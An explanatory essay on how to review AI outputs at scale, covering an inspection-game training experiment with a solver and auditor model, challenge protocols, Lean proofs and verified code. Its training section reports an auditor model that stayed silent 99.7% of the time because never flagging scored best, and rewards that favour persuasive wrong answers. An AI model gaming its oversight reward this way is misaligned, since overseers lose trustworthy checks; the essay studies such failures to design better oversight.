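Agarwal and colleagues turn the inspection game into rewards for two models, a solver that answers and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answer. By an incentive they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that a model thinks about its rewards. Training discourages wrong answers if

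audit probability × (reward for a correct answer − reward for a caught error) > extra reward for a wrong answer.

The extra reward replaces the contractor's $20 saving. It exists because ordinary training can favour persuasive answers that are wrong. The equilibrium resembles the contractor's: the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the audit rate only on the solver's. Models in training may never settle at this equilibrium, so the researchers adjust the rewards as training proceeds:

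1. The solver writes a program or declines the problem.
2. The auditor writes one test that should fail if the program has a bug, or stays silent.
3. Both models train on a set of rewards for outcomes such as a correct program, a caught bug or a false alarm.
4. After each round, a controller measures the results and chooses one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It favours sets that have worked well but keeps trying the others.

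The scoring scale gives 1 for a correct program that the auditor accepts, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. The experiment ran two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for 80 rounds.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards, first round | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards, last round | 28.6% |
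| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Part of the improvement came from declining more problems. The solver mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% under fixed 0-or-1 rewards, but it solved fewer problems. The researchers ran each method only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

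Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game, since a better solver gives the auditor less to find. But almost 60% of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong at the end of that run, so errors were not rare. The reward values may be another explanation. The auditor earned 1 point for catching a bug and lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. Deliberately staying silent about a faulty program carried no penalty, so an auditor that wrote poor tests could score best by writing none.

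### Random review of unflagged answers

Agarwal and colleagues propose a remedy that they did not test in these experiments. A judge, who could be a person, reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the others. The random draw takes place after the auditor decides, and neither model can see it. If the judge finds an error the auditor missed, both models receive a penalty, so an auditor can no longer hide the solver's errors by never flagging anything.

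The same procedure would work with a contractor. Suppose an AI checker flags 55% of defective outputs, and people review all flagged outputs and 1% of the rest, catching 80% of the defects in what they review. A contractor who carelessly submits a defective output then has about a 44% chance of paying the penalty, so a penalty of just over $45 would be enough to deter a contractor who could save $20 by being careless. If the checker stopped flagging anything, the chance would fall to 0.8%, and the penalty would have to exceed $2,500. A company that wants protection against a failed checker should therefore set the penalty above $2,500.

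If developers record unreviewed answers as correct and train on them, they may reward errors that both the auditor and the random sample missed.

### How a challenge protocol works

In audits, the company decides who checks. In a *challenge protocol*, anyone can check an output and dispute it before it becomes final. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, describe one for tasks performed by AI agents:

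1. A customer publishes a task, with rules for how to do it and how to judge it.
2. A solver puts down a deposit, does the task and submits the result with supporting evidence.
3. During a fixed period, anyone may challenge the result by putting down a deposit and presenting evidence of an error.
4. One or more verifiers, who also have deposits at stake, rule for the solver or the challenger. The loser forfeits its deposit.
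5. Anyone may challenge the ruling, which sends the dispute to a new verifier. The process ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged for the whole period.

The solver's deposit works like the penalty in an audit, except that the company holds the money in advance. If P is the probability of an error, F the cost of showing it and B the solver's deposit, Shi and Joo give

challenger's expected gain = P × B − F

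solver's expected loss from a wrong result = P × B.

A challenge is worthwhile if B > F / P. If the challenger also risks a deposit C, its expected gain falls by (1 − P) × C. A verifier's deposit must also be greater than F / P to make it worthwhile to challenge the verifier's wrong rulings.

This condition does not make honesty the solver's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever others do, although Shi and Joo conclude that it does. The condition compares the deposit with the challenger's cost but leaves out what the solver gains by cheating. Suppose the deposit is $500, a challenge costs $50 and P is 20%. The condition holds, since $50 / 0.2 = $250, which is below the $500 deposit. A solver that submits a wrong result expects to lose $100, but if it saves $200 by skipping the work, it still expects to gain $100 by cheating.

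The two formulas also use P for different probabilities. For the challenger, P is the chance that the result is wrong, while for the solver it is the chance that someone successfully challenges a wrong result. If solvers are honest, the first probability is close to zero, and challengers have no reason to check. If nobody checks, the second is also zero, and cheating is profitable. So honesty can't be a dominant strategy, because it depends on somebody checking.

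The argument also assumes that for every wrong result, at least one participant can find and demonstrate the error at finite cost. But a finite cost can still be too high. If it takes $5,000 of expert work to refute a claim backed by a $500 deposit, no one will do it for the money. Some errors also cannot be demonstrated briefly, such as the omission of the most important competitor from a market report. Shi and Joo accept that a protocol must be limited to tasks whose errors people can practically demonstrate, which excludes much of the work that is hardest to review.

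### The verifier's dilemma

In the *verifier's dilemma*, challengers earn nothing if nobody cheats, so they stop checking. *opML* (2024), which applies challenge protocols to machine learning, presents this as a version of the inspection game. Open challenges differ from company audits because a company can promise to audit but cannot promise that strangers will check.

As with bounties, the reward must rise as errors become rarer. If a check costs $50 and never misses an error, the solver's deposit must exceed $2,500 when 2% of outputs are defective and $50,000 when only 0.1% are defective.

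*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves a more general result. If verifiers report only "success" or "fail", and an honest check never fails honest work, no payment rule has a stable outcome in which both the producer and the verifiers are always honest. When the producer is honest, a verifier who reports "success" without checking gives the same report as one who checked, and saves the effort. To avoid this, a protocol has to include some errors or require a report that only someone who did the check could write.

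The dilemma has received the most attention in *optimistic rollups*, systems that process transactions outside a main blockchain to save money. An operator posts the results with a deposit, and the results become final unless someone proves fraud within a set period, usually seven days. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models one operator and one validator. In the main example, a check costs 1/24 of the deposit, a successful theft gains the operator 24 times the deposit, and a validator who catches an attempted theft receives half the deposit.

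Landis claims an equilibrium in which the operator is honest about 70% of the time. This is a mistake, because at that rate the validator would earn more by checking every time. With the same numbers, the equilibrium is for the operator to cheat 1 time in 12 and the validator to check 24 times in 25. Some cheating remains, so the main conclusion still holds. Unlike in the earlier inspection game, doubling the deposit would halve the cheating, because the validator receives part of the deposit.

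Random audits would work poorly in this example. If a caught thief loses both the deposit and the stolen money, the audit rate must exceed

gain / (gain + deposit) = 24 / 25 = 96%.

For the contractor who can save $20 by cheating and has $500 at stake, the same formula gives an audit rate of about 4% if every audit detects cheating. Audits greatly reduce the checking work only when the penalty is large compared with the gain from cheating.

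There is little evidence from working systems. Landis wrote in 2023 that the dilemma had not yet caused practical problems, because the existing rollups had not opened the operator's role to outsiders. People ran validators without expecting rewards, for example because they had money in the system or needed the data. Customers who depend on AI outputs may similarly check them without being paid, but routine outputs that matter to only one customer would probably get few such checks.

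### Forced errors

One answer to the dilemma is to ensure that there are always errors to find. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes how Truebit, a system for checking computations done outside a blockchain, requires participants to post wrong results occasionally. These *forced errors* let challengers earn rewards even when nobody cheats. They resemble sentinel tasks, but are open to anyone who chooses to look instead of being assigned to hired reviewers.

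The reward follows the formula for sentinels. If 1% of outputs contain forced errors, a check costs $50 and the detection rate is 80%, the reward for finding each forced error must be at least 50 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $6,250. For a $500 deposit to deter a $20 saving, challengers have to check a little over 5% of outputs, chosen unpredictably. The rewards would cost about $25,000 a week, as much as the team's own 500 audits. Forced errors therefore save money only if outsiders can check more cheaply than the team. They may also be worth using if customers don't trust the company to audit its own work.

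Like sentinels, forced errors have to be hidden among ordinary outputs and corrected before a customer uses them. Landis warns that if only certain operators, such as those belonging to the foundation behind a blockchain, make deliberate mistakes, validators may check only those operators' work. Somebody also has to pay for the deposits these operators lose.

Landis also considers hiding small rewards inside correct results, where only a proper check would reveal them. Checking is worthwhile if the average reward covers its cost. Arbitrum, a large rollup, introduced *attention challenges*, in which validators risk a penalty if they fail to check. These challenges suit computations with one right answer. For a report, a company could ask reviewers questions that they can answer only after reading the sources, but it would have to write and grade them.

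### Producers who challenge themselves

A dishonest producer can recover its deposit by challenging its own work from a second account. If the first successful challenger receives the whole deposit, the producer can wait until somebody else is about to expose it, then challenge first and lose almost nothing.

*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) models this problem, assuming that up to half of the challengers may work for the producer. If only one challenger can win and the producer sells priority in the queue, its accomplices can outbid the others because their payments go back to the producer. Honest challengers then lose whatever they spent on checking. If an outside party sells priority, competition for first place can use up the reward. If the winner is chosen at random, the reward has to grow with the number of challengers,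 since each has a smaller chance of getting it.

Lee and colleagues find that splitting the reward among all successful challengers and destroying part of the deposit works better. Suppose five people each spend $50 to challenge a result with a $500 deposit, and two of them work for the producer. If the protocol pays out 60% of the deposit and destroys 40%, each challenger receives $60, which covers the cost. The producer's side gets back $120 and loses $380. Honest challengers would lose money if the protocol paid out less than 50%, but a higher payout lets the producer recover more.

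The deposit still has to grow with the number of challengers. A $500 deposit cannot cover the costs of more than ten people who spend $50 each, even if the protocol destroys none of it. The model solves the collusion problem but not the verifier's dilemma, because it assumes that at least one honest person checks and that honest challenges always succeed.

### Matters of opinion

Challenge protocols work best when the judge can settle a dispute by rerunning a calculation. It is much harder to rule on whether a report is balanced or a design is good enough. If judges wrongly reject 20% of the sound outputs that are challenged, a challenger with no real evidence has a one in five chance of winning a $500 deposit. By the same rule as for bounty reports, the challenge is profitable on average if the challenger's own deposit is less than $125 (0.2 × $500 = 0.8 × $125). A $125 deposit also discourages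 people who have found a real problem but are unsure how the judge will rule. The company can reduce this uncertainty by asking narrower questions, such as whether each figure in a report matches its source. Shi and Joo suggest publishing rules of interpretation and following earlier rulings, which would also help producers know what they are promising.

### Small producers

Deposits favour producers with a lot of money. A contractor that submits 100 outputs a week, each with a $500 deposit and a one-week challenge period, has $50,000 tied up at any time. A contractor that supplied all 10,000 outputs would need $5 million. An audit penalty requires no money in advance, but a company may be unable to collect it from a small contractor that has gone out of business.

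Low audit rates with high penalties are also risky for small producers. Das and colleagues found that the company can audit less if it raises penalties, but this treats a 5% chance of losing $500 as equivalent to a 0.5% chance of losing $5,000. The two may be equivalent for a large supplier, but losing $5,000 could put a freelancer out of business, and even a careful freelancer can make an honest mistake. For small producers, a company could audit more often, charge less per defect and hold back part of the payment until the challenge period ends. The prospect of losing future work is also a penalty, though it has little effect on someone who plans to leave.

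### The final judge

Every dispute needs a final ruling. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the losing side can appeal once for free. If the loser always appeals, the final ruling is still wrong 10% of the time, because the second judge decides every case.

An appeal deposit can reduce the error rate if both sides know who is right. Suppose each judge independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. An appellant gains $500 if the appeal succeeds and loses a $100 deposit if it fails. The side that is wrong would lose $40 on average by appealing (0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 100), so it accepts a ruling against it. The side that is right would gain $440 on average, so it appeals. The final ruling is then wrong only if both judges make a mistake, which happens 1% of the time. If neither side knows who is right, as in many subjective disputes, the deposit can't discourage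 only the side that is wrong.

It also fails if the judges share a blind spot, which can happen when several AI judges are built on the same model. Shi and Joo therefore ask for independent and diverse verifiers, and let the hardest disputes move to a more secure system. For a rollup, that system is the main blockchain, which can settle the facts by running the disputed step itself.

For most AI outputs, the last appeal goes to a human expert, whose time is limited. If people challenge 1% of the team's 10,000 outputs and each ruling takes two hours, rulings will use 200 of its 250 weekly review hours. Disputes take less time when the two sides agreed in advance on a precise statement of what counts as correct, because the judge then only has to decide whether the output meets it.

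## Checking a specification instead of the whole output

A *specification* is a precise statement of what an output must do or prove. If a machine can establish that an output meets its specification, people don't have to read the output. They only need to check that the specification describes the right thing and that the checking machinery is sound. This saves the most time when the specification is much shorter than the output, such as a one-line theorem with a 100-page proof.

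### A specification that is too weak

Suppose an AI system writes a function that sorts a list of payments by amount. A correct specification has two requirements, which must hold for every possible input:

- **Order:** the amounts in the output never decrease.
- **Same contents:** the output has the same amounts as the input, each the same number of times.

Someone in a hurry might write down only the order requirement. The table shows four possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 2, 1].

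| Output | Order | Same contents |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | No |
| [ ] (an empty list) | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 2, 1] | No | Yes |

If a company sorts four payments with a function that removes duplicates, the function could return [1, 2, 3] and lose one of two payments of the same amount. A machine could still validly prove that the function meets the order requirement for every input. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input would not be enough either, because a function could meet both requirements by returning [1, 1, 1, 1].

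A specification can also be too strict. If it required each amount to be larger than the one before, no function could sort this list without dropping a payment.

A good way to review a specification is to look for a bad output that meets it and a good output that doesn't. AI systems can help find them, since a person can confirm an example like [1, 2, 3] at a glance.

### How a proof assistant works

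A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the one that AI companies have used for most of their recent mathematical results. A very short Lean theorem looks like this:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here just refers to a fact in Lean's library. Longer theorems follow the same pattern:

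1. A person or an AI system writes the formal statement.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, often using *tactics*, which are commands that make Lean work out some of the steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps.
4. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Users need to trust the proof checker's kernel but not the author of the proof. A sound kernel accepts no wrong proofs, so even a million attempts by an AI system don't make a false theorem more likely to pass. By contrast, an AI release filter that accepts 45% of wrong outputs will soon accept one if the producer keeps trying.

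Lean allows proofs to rest on unproved claims. An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but anyone can declare another, including the very theorem they want to prove. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so that people can write an outline and fill in the details later. Lean prints a warning, but as the software company noze points out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, it still accepts everything built on a lemma that contains `sorry`. A reader can check for both problems in seconds by having Lean list all the axioms behind a theorem, because the list also reveals any `sorry`.

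`sorry` is also useful in a *challenge file*, which states a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. A program called comparator checks that a separate proof establishes exactly that statement without extra axioms. A reviewer can read the challenge file and its definitions and leave checking the proof to comparator.

### What people still have to check

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the informal claim. In 2022, a reader noticed that one of the problems OpenAI had used to showcase its Lean prover defined the function f where it should have defined g. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI replied that the typo made the problem much easier, though the proof was still valid for the statement as written. Student contractors had written the statements, and Polu said that this was not the first such mistake (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2022).

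Definitions can mislead too. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 because the natural numbers include no negatives, so a statement that uses subtraction may look right to a mathematician but mean something else. Extra assumptions are also a danger, because if a theorem assumes something impossible, such as a natural number below 0, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

These mistakes are more common among solved problems than among problems in general, because an AI system solves the easy ones first. Suppose people formalise 1,000 open conjectures and 2% of the statements contain a slip that makes them easy. If an AI system proves those 20 and 5% of the other 980, 20 of its 69 proofs (29%) will be of the wrong statement. The kernel would accept all 69, so people should read the statement again after a proof arrives, particularly if the proof is surprisingly short.

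People also have to check that a result is new, because a Lean proof doesn't show that. In 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems as open, had meant only that he did not know of a solution.

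Crediting earlier work is a related problem. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results and said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model had formalised each argument in Lean. noze found the files in order, with no `sorry` in the ten main files and only the three standard axioms. But the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that the press release left out two recent papers that had made progress on one of the problems, in group theory. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper itself.

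An audit note also records a reversed condition in one of the August proofs. Suppose a paper states a theorem about networks with *at least* ten connections, but the Lean version says *at most* ten. The kernel would certify a theorem that nobody meant to prove. If the error were in the paper instead, readers would get a wrong statement with a valid certificate attached. A search for `sorry` or extra axioms detects neither error, but a person can detect both by comparing the two statements.

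### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A formal proof may differ from the original proof even if their statements match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², an expression that is negative at x = 0. When they asked the model to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who concluded that the original proof was correct would have been wrong, even though the theorem was true.

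They found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

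Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative bound has no machine-checked proof of it.

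The three researchers also prove that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. I would not draw a practical conclusion from this, because the proof covers every possible text, including very ambiguous ones, and doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. AI can also help find the errors. When asked to compare the paper's lemma with the Lean code, GPT-6 Astra found the missing derivative in under four minutes. People then only had to confirm that one discrepancy, which is much less work than comparing the two proofs themselves.

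### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by the same unreleased model on GitHub. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI grouped them into families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

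| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | about 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |
| Other manuscripts revised | 14 |

OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the 372 families do not imply a success rate of 9%. The 42% comes from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which counts the manuscripts left after the withdrawals.

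A sign error led to all three withdrawals. It invalidated the argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The 14 revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and a fix to one outdated citation. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so readers can see what changed. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, but Infobae, an Argentine news site, cites a report that outside experts found it.

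The withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proofs, though the reports of the withdrawal don't confirm this. If they had, and the formal statements matched the written theorems, the theorems would have been true despite the sign error, and OpenAI could have repaired the written arguments. This reasoning doesn't apply to all 14 revisions, because a paper whose main theorem has a valid Lean proof can still contain an unclear hypothesis or an outdated citation.

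Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only errors somebody caught within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expects more errors, and the OSVerify checker found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, and worries mainly about those without Lean proofs. There are about 216 of these if each family has one main result. If experts read a random 60 of them and found no serious errors, they could conclude that fewer than about 5% had any, assuming the experts missed none in the ones they read.

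The Lean proofs also reduce total reading. First Proof's paid referees needed about a day and a half per proof, and at that rate the 372 main results would take about 560 expert days. If checking a formal statement takes a quarter of a day, the 156 formalised results would take 39 days and the other 216 would take 324, for a total of about 360. That would save about a third of the time, though only for experts who want to know whether the theorems are true. Those who want to understand the proofs would still have to read them.

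Coverage is also uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### How AI companies should release proofs

OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine unpaid mathematicians and physicists who operate independently of any AI company. A week before the release, the group published its recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after more than 600 people replied to its survey. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper, it should go through ordinary peer review. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

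- formalise the proof as far as possible, include a challenge file, and state clearly what it has not formalised;
- search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, even if the model found them independently;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

OpenAI said how many problems it had posed but did not give the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland also wants to see the problems the model could not solve, which would help mathematicians judge how selective the release was.

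Townsend thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. I agree, because experts could have started with statements that were quick to check while the company worked on the rest. The objection is that some fields lack the formal definitions a proof needs, and waiting for them could delay useful results by years. AGMAI allows for this, provided the company labels each paper honestly.

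A correct proof can also be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lean could confirm that the solution is correct without making it clearer.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released two and withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the foundations of particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the physicists first want to be convinced that the proof is correct. Until they publish it, nobody else can check the proof or its specification.

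The previous week, 32 mathematicians had met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should respond to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that experts guide the libraries of definitions it depends on. It adds that authors remain responsible for their claims even when those claims have been checked formally or by AI.

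### Tests and verified code

Programmers also use specifications, but most of them check only some of the possible inputs. Take the faulty sorting function that removes duplicates.

An ordinary *test* consists of one input and its expected output. If the programmer tests whether [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], the faulty function passes because the list has no duplicates.

In a *property-based test*, the programmer writes a general requirement, such as "same contents", and a tool checks it on many random inputs. Whether the test finds a fault depends on how the tool chooses those inputs. Suppose it generates 100 lists of five whole numbers. If the numbers range from 1 to 100, about ten lists will contain a duplicate, and the test will almost certainly expose the fault. If they range from 1 to 1,000,000, the chance that at least one of the 100 lists contains a duplicate is only about 0.1%.

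*Verified code* comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification for every input. Nobody could complete such a proof for the faulty function if the specification required the same contents.

| Method | What people have to do | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | Choose inputs and work out the right answers | All other inputs |
| Property-based tests | Write the requirements and decide how to generate inputs | Inputs that the tool rarely generates |
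| Verified code | Write and review a full specification and its assumptions | Anything outside the specification, and any unverified code around it |

Verification used to take too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof that Klein and colleagues described in 2009 took about 11 person-years, or one for every 800 lines.

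AI has made the proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and on 27% in Lean. Newer models would probably do better. On Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, most of them mathematical, the best AI prover has solved 264.

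Specifications are still harder to trust. In *VERINA* (2025), another test of AI-written Lean code, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. If the same model writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can misread the request and repeat the mistake in all three, and the proof will still pass. People should therefore write the specification themselves or review it before they see the code.

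Proofs also depend on assumptions about things they don't cover. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and the others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers found none in the parts of the systems that the proofs covered. This is good evidence that verification works, and that reviewers should spend their time on the specifications, the tools, and the connections to unverified code.

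A simpler example is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. The textbook version finds the middle by adding two positions and dividing by 2. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but a computer's integers have a maximum size, and in a very large list the sum can exceed it. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years. A textbook had proved the method correct, but the proof assumed that integers have no maximum size.

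### Work without a full specification

The main objection to this approach is that most work has no full specification. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a market report balanced or a design easy to use. Even in software, customers often discover what they want only after trying a first version. A full software specification can also be as long and as hard to review as the code.

However, many outputs have parts that a machine can check. In a market report, it can check that:

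- every total equals the sum of its rows;
- every figure matches the source spreadsheet;
- every source in the bibliography exists.

An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, summarised by Retraction Watch, found that about one in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A program can search for each reference, but someone still has to judge whether a real source supports the claim.

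In the running example, suppose 30% of the 80 defects in the team's unread outputs break a rule like these. If the rules are right and a program applies them to every output, it finds 24 defects a week without any review hours. Finding the same 24 by random review would cost about $179,000. The other 56 defects remain, and they will be kinds that are harder to define, such as a missing competitor or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

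Partial checks can also make reviewers less careful. A report with correct totals and real references looks reliable, and a reviewer who sees a green tick may assume the machine has checked the conclusions too. The team should therefore show reviewers which requirements a machine has checked and ask them to spend their time on the rest.

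## Letting one review cover many outputs

Some judgements apply to more than one output. If 2,000 code changes make the same substitution, a person can approve it once. If 400 reports quote the same sales table, one person can check the table for all of them. If an AI agent has done a task well for months, its next output may need less scrutiny. This saves reading, but a mistaken approval affects every output that relies on it.

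### Approving a rule

Engineers at Google often have to make the same small edit in thousands of places, for example to replace an old function with a new one. Wright, in *Large-Scale Changes*, describes the procedure:

1. The author writes a short proposal, and a committee of about a dozen experienced engineers discusses it.
2. The author generates the edits with a tool. A program called Rosie splits them into small changes that can go ahead separately.
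3. Rosie runs every test that depends on the changed files.
4. A *global approver*, who has the right to approve changes anywhere in the code, uses a program that accepts edits matching the expected pattern.
5. The approver reads the edits that don't match, for example because someone else changed the same lines.

When a change touched many pieces of code, Google used to ask the owners of each piece to review their part. The owners trusted the authors and often only glanced at the edits, so Google now consults them only when a change needs their knowledge of the code. One expert who knows how an edit can go wrong is probably a better reviewer than a hundred owners who glance at it. Fuchsia, an operating system project at Google, publishes its list of global approvers. Candidates must have shown that they can make changes across the whole codebase, and existing approvers get at least one business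 day to discuss each candidate.

Suppose 2,000 of a team's edits apply one rule and 60 of them don't match the pattern. The team should check those 60 and a random sample of the 1,940 that match, because the pattern itself may be wrong.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Review the rule and the pattern | 8 |
| Read the 60 exceptions | 30 |
| Check 75 random matching edits | 37.5 |
| **Total** | **75.5** |
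| Read all 2,000 outputs separately | 1,000 |

If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty edits they check, the sample has a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 5% of the matching edits, but only a 45% chance if the fault affects 1%. Reviewers should therefore also pick some edits from unusual places, such as very old files.

### Migrations with and without AI

Google recently adapted much of its software to run on Arm processors as well as x86 ones. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,156 code changes from this project. Google's Rosie tool generated 84% of them from fixed rules, and many just added a line to a configuration file. Those changes made up only 14% of the lines edited, so most of the larger changes were left to people.

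Early on, code owners refused to migrate 5% of packages. The refusal rate later fell to 0.6%, and in the final phase global approvers handled the changes. After release, a monitoring program compared crashes and error rates on the two processors and took an application off Arm if it did worse there. In one large group of applications, engineers rolled back 1.8% in early testing and less than 0.8% in the final phase. These figures cover only faults that people or the monitoring program detected.

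AI-made migrations have saved much less review. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers replaced 32-bit identification numbers with 64-bit ones, because a system can run out of the shorter numbers. A language model produced the first version of 443 of the 595 changes. The tool discarded a file if the model gave no complete answer, changed only the spacing, wrote code that did not parse, judged its own change unnecessary, or broke the build or the tests. The developers then edited 229 of the 443 changes, and 306 reviewers from 149 teams took part in the final review. The developers estimated that the migration took half as long as before, but it still needed about one reviewer for every two changes. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) also reports that people reviewed AI-generated migration code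 in the same way as any other code.

An instruction to a language model is a poor substitute for a fixed rule. A fixed program makes the same edit wherever the same pattern occurs, so its mistakes repeat and reviewers can find them by checking a sample. A model may edit 99 files correctly and make an irrelevant change in the next one. A team can still approve AI edits by pattern if a separate program checks every finished edit. For example, that program can confirm that an edit changes a number from 32 to 64 bits and does nothing else, regardless of who wrote it.

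The program can't detect whether the model left out a second edit. In an example from Ziftci and colleagues, the code reads the first bit of a number by shifting the number 31 places. With 64-bit numbers it has to shift 63 places, but the old version still compiles, so someone has to write a test for this or notice the 31.

AI may eventually handle more of the irregular changes. Christopher and colleagues reversed 245 old changes and asked an AI agent to repair the resulting build and test failures. It succeeded in 30% of cases. Newer models would probably do better, but some of that 30% may be wrong fixes that the tests did not catch.

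### Sharing reviews

An *attestation* is a signed record of who checked what, how, and with what result. It lets other people use a review without repeating it. For the sales table that 400 reports quote, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Hash of the table file | Stops anyone from applying the review to a different file |
| Reviewer | Alice Jones, finance team | Lets others decide whether to trust the reviewer |
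| Criteria | Every figure matches the ledger | Sets out what the reviewer checked |
| Evidence | The comparison with the ledger | Lets others repeat the check |
| Signature | Made with Alice's private key | Shows that her key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since |

A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different hash. After Alice has checked the table, a program can compare hashes to confirm that all 400 reports use that exact file. People still have to judge whether each report draws the right conclusions from it. In software or mathematics, the evidence could be a formal proof.

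Mozilla developed cargo-vet to share reviews of packages written in the programming language Rust. When Mozilla announced the tool in a message republished by LWN, its Firefox browser depended on almost 400 outside packages that the company had no systematic way to audit. Cargo-vet blocks a new package until someone on the project, or at an organisation the project trusts, has audited it.

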